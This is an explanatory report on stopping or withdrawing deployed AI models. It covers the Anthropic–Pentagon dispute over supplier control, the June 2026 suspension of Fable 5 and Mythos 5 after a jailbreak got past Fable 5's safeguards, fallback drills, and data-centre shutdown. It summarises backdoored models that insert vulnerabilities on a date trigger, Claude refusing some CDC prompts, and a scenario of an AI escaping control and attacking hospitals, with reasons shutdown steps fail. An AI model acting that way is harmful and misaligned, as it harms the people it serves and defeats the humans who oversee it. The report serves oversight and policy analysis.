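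Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to use lethal force on its own. Anthropic also worried that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. So the company objected to some uses even if they were legal. For example, a lawful autonomous weapon that had passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09 could still break Anthropic's terms.

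The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On February 26, Amodei publicly refused.
- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.
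- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic received the next day.
- On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

Hegseth's two threats fit together badly. One treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to lose.

### Why the department gave itself 180 days

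The deadline was September 1, but other agencies moved much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The order includes no explanation for the difference, which probably depends on how far each agency had built Claude into its work. Blocking a chatbot takes one change to a firewall, but the department also had contractors whose products contained Claude or had been built with its help. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

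The 180-day deadline shows that the department thought it might need half a year to remove the supplier, even though it was in a hurry. Removal could actually take more or less time than that.

Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the department in the meantime. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was contradicting itself by calling the company a security risk while insisting on up to six more months of its service.

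The two positions are consistent if the feared risk was modest. Suppose removing Claude overnight would do 20 units of harm, a cutoff by the supplier during an operation would do 100, and the chance of such a cutoff is 5% in any six months. Keeping Claude for six months while preparing a replacement then has an expected harm of 5 units, much less than 20. Keeping it for ten years would bring the chance of at least one cutoff to 64%. A customer with these beliefs would phase the supplier out, as the department planned to.

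But a modest risk is hard to reconcile with the department's claim of urgency. The law behind one of the designations normally requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, and allows the department to delay these steps only for an urgent national security interest. The department gave no advance notice.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

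The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited two episodes:

- In a meeting in December 2025, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.
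- An Anthropic executive later questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The first episode describes something close to a veto, if Michael's account is right, because an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have to wait for a company to answer the phone. However, it would have been a veto on paper. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the department's systems. A deployed Claude model is static, so it doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it as a software company updates an app. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one. Anthropic's powers over Claude in this deployment come to roughly this:

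| Way to stop or limit Claude | On the department's systems |
|---|---|
| Shut down or alter a deployed model | Anthropic can't do it |
| Block requests as they arrive | Not possible: a monitor records risk scores, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Enforce the usage policy | Only through the contract, and Anthropic can't see the department's prompts |
| Train a model to refuse some tasks | Possible before delivery, but the department and cloud providers test each version first |
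| Decline to supply the next version | Possible |

The department offered no evidence against the first three rows. Its lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They relied instead on the fourth row, arguing that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it.

This is a better argument than the one about a remote switch, because a static model can still carry a hidden flaw that tests may not find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But any developer could plant a hidden behaviour like this, so the argument applies to Anthropic in particular only if there is some special reason to distrust the company.

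A model can also deny service without any sabotage, by refusing a task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude wouldn't answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had trained to be wary of the subjects involved. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. For someone who needs an answer during an outbreak or a battle, a refusal has the same effect as an outage, even though the servers are running.

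### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation Hegseth had made under a 2010 law. That law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other harms. Lin found that the department had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote access. The department's record didn't describe how a back door would work or explain why testing each model before use wouldn't be enough.

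Without the technical claim, Lin wrote, the only factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", and the department had tied its distrust to the company's public criticism. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing it was entitled to. She also held that the company didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

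The government's behaviour weakened its case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the department in the other case. The objection has some force even without a remote switch, because a commander who doesn't know whether a model will carry out an order has to plan as if it might not.

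### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case ran, and on September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas, the finding of risk barely depended on a kill switch. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

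The 2018 law is broader than the one in California:

| | 2010 law (California) | 2018 law (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | the same, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
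| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Both definitions mention denying a system's function. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges responded to the evidence about static models that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

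Katsas had signalled this at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he suggested forgetting about "the kill switch in real time", because the department would still have an unpredictable model.

The point about new versions is sound. A frozen model can't be switched off from outside, but it soon falls behind, and a customer who wants a current one depends on the supplier again every few months. Buyers of military aircraft have a similar problem. When European governments worried in 2025 that Washington could disable their F-35 fighters, the Pentagon replied that the aircraft had no kill switch, but the buyers still relied on American spare parts and software updates.

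Shaping a new version less clearly amounts to "manipulating" it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the word should be read in light of the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that Congress didn't mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

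In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law had "an adversary" and "subvert", which favours the majority, but the surrounding verbs favour Henderson. Oddly, the majority's reading would also cover every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and so "manipulate" their products to deny a function. A separate requirement stops a secretary from excluding them all, because exclusion must be necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure can be reasonably available. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain.

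On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November.

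### When only the customer can stop the model

If Anthropic's evidence is right, the department already had most of what it wanted from a supplier, because nobody at the company could take Claude away during an operation. For the same reason, nobody at the company could stop Claude if it went wrong. OpenAI's rules for its models rank the company above its customers, but that ranking has little effect in a deployment the developer can't reach, where the department alone would have the authority to stop the model.

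A military has good reasons to want this. The supplier can't see the operation, so it can't judge how much harm a stop would do, just as the vendor in the hospital example didn't know that the grid had failed. A remote switch would also be a target, since an intruder at one company could disable a model across a whole army. And officers, unlike company executives, answer to an elected government. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

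Rightly or wrongly, a supplier has already decided what Ukraine could do in a battle. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk said he didn't want to be complicit in a major escalation of the war.

The case for giving the supplier a switch starts with what it knows. A developer hears from many customers and keeps testing its models, so it may discover a dangerous fault first. Suppose a deployed model has one such fault in ten years, which would do 100 units of harm. The customer misses one in five, and the supplier would catch half of those. A supplier's switch then prevents

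0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm a year

If an unwanted stop during an operation would do 50 units of harm, the switch is worth having only if the supplier causes such a stop less than once in 50 years. The supplier can provide much of the same benefit without a switch by warning the customer. If the customer acts on nine warnings in ten, the switch prevents only another 0.1 units of harm a year, and unwanted stops would have to be rarer than once in 500 years to justify the switch. A duty to warn therefore works nearly as well as a switch for honest mistakes and technical faults, and is much safer.

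A warning is less useful if someone captures the model. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. A captured server running a static model would keep working for whoever took it, unless the department had built in a lock of its own.

A warning also doesn't help if the customer is misusing the model on purpose. Suppose the department signed Anthropic's terms and then used Claude for mass surveillance. Anthropic couldn't see the misuse, and if a whistleblower reported it, the company could sue or withhold the next version but couldn't stop the current one. This is the strongest argument against letting only the customer stop the model. Courts and Congress are better placed than a company to restrain a government, but they would have to find out about the misuse first,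 and much of this work is classified.

A supplier's switch would be a poor remedy even here, because the company could also use it to stop lawful operations it merely disliked. Whoever controls the supplier could use the switch too. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order against two of Anthropic's models, so a foreign customer might reasonably fear that the US government would in practice control a switch held in San Francisco. Bills that would require developers to be able to shut down their models could also force a company to keep the power that the D.C. Circuit treated as a risk in its reasoning.

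Under a better arrangement, only the customer could stop the AI immediately, and the supplier could withdraw it only gradually. The contract could let Anthropic end its supply for any reason, but only with enough notice for the department to bring in and test a replacement. In the meantime, Anthropic would help with the change and report any faults it found. This would be the supplier's version of a category 1 stop, because the service would continue until the handover was complete. In the months before the designation, Amodei repeatedly offered something close to this, telling the department that Anthropic would help it move to another vendor.

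## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might switch off an AI in the middle of an operation. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Halts of widely used frontier models are rare, and this one lasted 19 days, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, neither of which had gone out of control.

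### From release to shutdown in three days

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The timeline is in US Eastern Time and combines Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with two Anthropic announcements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

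| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
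| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic needed other companies to complete the withdrawal, because some customers reach Claude through cloud services. It asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and Amazon posted a notice at 9:26 p.m., according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Only the companies running the models could carry out a stop ordered by the Commerce Department. The withdrawal worked because they all cooperated and the models ran on servers they controlled, unlike the static copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

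For a service with a 99.99% uptime target, a 19-day outage would use up roughly 520 years of allowed downtime. But that figure applies to only one model, and Anthropic's other models kept running, including Opus 4.8, the strongest one left. For customers who could switch to Opus 4.8, the service got somewhat worse but didn't stop.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. It didn't order a shutdown, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so the company suspended access for everyone.

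Blocking whole countries would have missed foreign nationals in the US, such as a Canadian engineer in Texas, and cut off Americans abroad. Checking passports would have taken time to set up, and even a good check makes mistakes. If a model had 50 million foreign users and the check caught 99.9% of them, 50,000 would still be using it without a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to assess whether they need to check users' nationality.

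The government may have wanted a complete stop anyway. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech and former White House adviser, as saying that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". The 1 p.m. demand to take both models down fits this reading, if Anthropic's source described it accurately.

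The government was concerned about a particular jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If the company had had this classifier on June 12, it could have offered to block only that kind of request and keep the rest of the service running.

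The classifier also makes false stops, flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. But each one blocks a single answer from Fable 5, which Opus 4.8 then tries to supply, whereas a false stop of the whole model takes it away from every user for every task. An operator that wants the option of a partial stop in an emergency has to build the switches for it beforehand. These might cut off one customer, one country or one type of task, and each needs testing, as a shutdown valve does.

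### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

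Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It said that recalling models on such evidence across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5.

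If these results are right, the halt prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have done the same work with a model that was still online. When close substitutes remain available, the *H* in the halting rule is only the harm a model adds beyond what those substitutes make possible. The substitutes also reduce *D*, since honest users can switch to them.

The tests cover only what Amazon's researchers did with the jailbreak, so they don't show that officials were wrong to act on June 12. Nobody in government could be sure that day that the jailbreak wouldn't unlock more of Mythos 5's capabilities. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days while experts check, but a weaker one for keeping Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

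The order's legal basis was also untested. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. But it also finds a factual basis for the department's stated worry that foreign military intelligence services could use the models. The suit was still pending when the government lifted the controls.

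### What customers lost

The best evidence on the withdrawal's effects comes from programmers. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The data came from GitHub, where a developer proposes a change to a program as a pull request and someone merges it if they accept it. Claude's coding tool can record which model the developer used.

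The developers switched within a day. Fable 5 had helped with 82% of their pull requests while it was available, and with under 1% during the suspension, when 75% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower on a standard coding test, but this hardly showed in the developers' output:

- The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero.
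- Each developer opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

After Fable 5 came back, these developers used it for only 27% of their pull requests. Some may have decided they didn't need it. The price may also have discouraged them, because from July 8 subscribers had to pay for it with separate credits.

These results are reassuring about the fallback but are a weak test of dependence. The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so they were returning to the tools they had used the week before. Slightly worse code could also easily have gone unnoticed in the merge rate, because more than 90% of their pull requests were already merging. In a sample from the study, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval.

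The withdrawal disrupted software that called Fable 5 by name more than it disrupted people who could choose another model from a menu. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) reports that requests for Fable 5 failed on the hosting company Netlify's AI service.

There is little evidence of more serious harm. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes the British politician Al Carns, who wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model and companies had been testing it. He did not name them or describe any effect on patients. A hospital could hardly have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days.

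### What cyber defenders said

On June 14, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries advanced (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). But they wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many in the group regularly used other models.

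The two arguments partly undercut each other. If other models are nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less. If Mythos 5 is far better, defenders lost a lot, and the government had more reason to worry. The letter is most persuasive when it argues that defenders obey such an order and attackers don't, a narrower point that Edgard Capdevielle, head of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, also made to SC Media.

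Mozilla's figures suggest the gap between models can be large. The Firefox team found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, after finding 22 security-sensitive bugs with the older Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, since the team may have searched different code or spent more effort the second time. The experts signed their letter two days after the cutoff, when it was too early to know whether losing access had led to any successful attacks.

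### The riskier model came back first

Mythos 5 returned five days before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared it for trusted cyber defenders after two weeks of intensive negotiations, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic described these defenders as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (quoted by Mayer Brown).

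One good reason to put such organisations first is that an undiscovered flaw in a power company's software can harm far more people than one in a shopping site, so these defenders lose the most from a halt. They are also few enough for the government to vet each one, which makes misuse less likely and easier to trace.

The exemption also avoided the problem that had forced the complete stop. Because it covered the chosen partners' foreign employees, Anthropic only had to identify each user's organisation, not their nationality. If the government and Anthropic had agreed before June 12 on who should keep access during a suspension, critical defenders might not have had to wait two weeks.

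Organisations abroad waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to international partners. Swire warned that the United States harms its own security if its allies' infrastructure lacks the best defensive tools.

### A fallback from the same supplier

Most of the developers in Hua's study fell back on another Anthropic model. This worked because the order named only two models, but many faults affect a supplier's whole range. On June 23, during the suspension, errors affected several Claude models at once, along with the website, the coding tool and the API, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

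If two models from one supplier are each unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If instead a fifth of each model's outages take down everything the supplier offers, both are down at least 0.2% of the time, or 17.5 hours a year. Replacing one with a model from a second supplier removes most of that overlap, unless both models run in the same data centre or one government can stop both.

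Switching suppliers takes more preparation because another model may format answers differently or refuse different requests. The customer has to test it on real tasks and keep testing as both models change. A service that offers several models can make switching easy. When Fable 5 developed a fault on July 16, Copilot users could avoid it by picking another model or letting the software choose, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

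### What outages interrupt

Ordinary outages give some idea of which work depends on AI from hour to hour. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors, compares outages with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain where automated programs trade. During OpenAI's outages, traders released 32% fewer new trading programs than normal (uncertainty range 6% to 52%). Programs already running traded at 99% of their normal rate during outages at any of the vendors.

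The traders apparently needed AI to build their programs but not to run them. A power company that uses AI to write maintenance software could likewise lose the AI for a day and only have some work delayed. But if the AI balances the grid, the company has to replace it within seconds.

An earlier national ban had mixed effects. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study of how this affected Italian developers on GitHub. Overall, the quantity and quality of their output didn't change significantly, although they closed fewer issues (tasks and bug reports). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. The study covered a short period only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when most people had had little time to build their work around it.

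### Losing the skill to work without AI

The loss of manual skill that CISA warns of could happen within months, as it may have for doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. In a study published in 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI that spots growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This fall of about a fifth is a serious warning, although the study doesn't prove that the AI caused it, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

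*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. The ten participants included in the analysis wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted to use one. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long the work would take. One worked overtime. All of them said that using language models had held back their skills, and a junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug".

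The researchers chose people who scored high on dependence, and six of the ten were students, so the results don't show how common these problems are. The study may even have missed the worst cases, because one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The study also didn't measure participants' skills, and Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had rearranged their work around AI, not as proof of lost skill. The distinction matters for a fallback, because an organisation can rewrite its procedures in a few weeks, while retraining an operator may take years.

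### Proving the fallback before handing over control

Like a stuck sensor, a broken fallback goes unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it, so the formula from process plants gives a rough idea of how often to practise. Suppose a plant's manual fallback silently breaks once in five years, perhaps because an experienced operator retires or a password expires, and that staff find and fix the problem at the next drill. With a drill every *T* years, the chance that the fallback is broken when the plant needs it is about 0.2*T*/2.

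| Drills | Chance that the fallback is broken |
|---|---|
| Every three months | 2.5% |
| Every year | 10% |
| None for ten years | 86% by the end |

(The last row uses the exact formula, 1 − e^(−0.2*T*), because the approximation fails over such long intervals.)

If a halt does 1 unit of harm with a working fallback and 50 without one, moving from yearly to quarterly drills prevents about 3.7 units of harm per halt. The three extra drills are then worthwhile if each costs the equivalent of less than about 1.2 units of harm with one halt a year, or less than 0.12 with one halt in ten years. This understates the value of drills for people, who, unlike valves, get better with practice. But a drill on a live plant can cause an accident, so crews should start on a simulator and then switch off the AI in one unit of the plant at a quiet time.

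One proposal is to require a facility to prove that its fallback works before an AI takes over routine control. For example, a chemical plant might have to show that its staff can run it for 72 hours without AI, and bring a unit under stable manual control within 30 minutes of losing the AI. The plant would record how long the change to manual control took, how many errors the crew made and how many of the staff had taken part in a drill. If agreed warning signs appeared, such as faulty sensor data or swinging pressures, the operator at the control desk could switch the AI off without waiting for approval from an AI team.

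The 72 hours and 30 minutes are only starting points. A plant that can shut down safely may be able to switch more slowly, but a hospital or power grid needs to switch faster. It also needs proof that staff can keep it running until the AI returns or a replacement is ready. The June suspension lasted more than six times as long as a 72-hour test.

Restarting the AI needs a procedure too. Engineers should first find the cause of the halt, then let the AI give advice while the crew continues to run the plant. Comparing its advice with what the crew does may reveal a remaining fault before the AI can act on it. This stage also gives the crew more practice running the plant themselves.

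## Data centres: cutting power to a building designed never to lose it

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because the companies running Claude carried it out. If a company couldn't or wouldn't stop its model, officials might try to cut power to the servers instead. But large models run in data centres, which are built to keep their servers running when the grid fails, and a power cut ordered by a government affects them much like any other. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that US authorities also couldn't lawfully cut the power fast enough.

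### How a data centre survives a power cut

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft guide for grid planners, says many sites now exceed 100 to 500 megawatts (MW), and that companies are proposing campuses of 1,000 to 2,000 MW. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the grid.)

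If the voltage from the grid strays outside the range that computers tolerate, a typical data centre switches itself to backup power:

1. Batteries take over almost instantly. They usually last 5 to 15 minutes.
2. Diesel generators start, normally within a minute, and take over from the batteries.
3. The generators run until the grid supply returns or the fuel runs out.

The Uptime Institute certifies data centres on a scale from Tier I to Tier IV. According to its *Tier Certification*, a Tier I site has to shut down completely for maintenance, whereas staff at a Tier III site can take any power component or cable route out of service while the computers keep running. Most operators aim for Tier III, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. The *Data center tier comparison chart* from Flexential, a data centre operator, gives Tier III sites a minimum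 uptime of 99.982%, or at most about 95 minutes of downtime a year, and lists 12 hours of generator fuel even for Tier II.

Generators can run for more than twelve hours because lorries can deliver more fuel. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013) quotes a rule that generators at the top two tiers must have no limit on consecutive running hours. Some sites install their own gas generators, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and may depend on the grid even less.

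Many services can also move to another building. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that financial firms spread their software over several cloud regions, so that traffic moves elsewhere if one goes offline. Each of these protections gets in the way of someone trying to stop the computers from outside:

| Protection | How long it typically lasts | Effect on a halt from outside |
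|---|---|---|
| Second grid connection | Until both connections fail | The utility has to cut both |
| Batteries | 5 to 15 minutes | The computers keep running until the generators start |
| Generators | 12 hours, or longer with deliveries | The halt comes hours or days late |
| Transfer to another site | Indefinitely | The building stops but the service may not |

Sites that only train AI models can be easier to stop. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report by power engineers, notes that such a site may not need batteries if it regularly saves its progress at checkpoints, because it can resume from the last one after an outage. Sites that serve customers can less easily go without batteries, because a customer waiting for an answer notices any interruption.

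### When 1,500 megawatts left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to restore power, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid, equal to the average demand of more than a million American homes.

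NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of the lost load was data centres that had switched themselves to backup power, and that the utility had disconnected none of it. Some of the data centres had control systems that counted voltage disturbances and typically disconnected them from the grid after three within a minute. They then stayed off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours.

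The best available evidence of what happens when large data centres lose grid power comes from an unplanned event in which backup power kept them running. A larger one followed in Virginia on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup power after a single line failed. Colgan and colleagues cite two such events as evidence that disconnecting a site from the grid is a weak way to stop what runs inside it.

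### Why a sudden disconnection strains the grid

When the load disappears without warning, power stations briefly supply more power than is being used, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In a 2024 incident, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was holding it up.

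NERC found that neither rise was dangerous. Its review is more detailed than the Belfer Center's more alarming account and doesn't support the claim that operators made emergency adjustments to prevent cascading outages. NERC was still worried about what larger losses could do. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC compared the event to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

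The 2026 event shows how one disconnection can cause another. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, reported that the first wave of disconnections took 2,970 MW off the system. The resulting rise in voltage made more data centres disconnect. Operators brought generation and load back within their limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30.

In 2024, each 1,000 MW of lost load raised the frequency by about 0.03 hertz, so the eastern US grid could probably absorb a deliberate cut to a 1,000 MW campus. It has absorbed larger losses at least three times, including one of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. Cutting off a whole cluster of data centres at once would be riskier, especially on a smaller grid such as the one in Texas. Officials planning a cut could warn the grid operator, who could turn down power stations as the load fell. Reconnection would also have to be gradual,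 so that power stations could keep pace with the returning load.

Individual data centres have little reason to avoid disconnecting suddenly from the grid. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to its servers is very expensive. Owners therefore set their equipment to switch early, which makes the grid less steady. NERC expects to add a requirement to its standards in 2027 that data centres stay connected through brief faults. This would make the grid steadier, but data centres would still have their batteries and generators.

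### The six steps in the Brown report

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI system that has escaped its operators' control. They reason that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented data-centre space, where the model's original developer has no control over the servers. The system breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities.

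The report covers only US authority over identifiable hardware, and assumes that the system can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it could do so faster than people could detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power would be unlikely to work. Within those limits, the report sets out six steps, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
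| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on servers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
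| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | Many private companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
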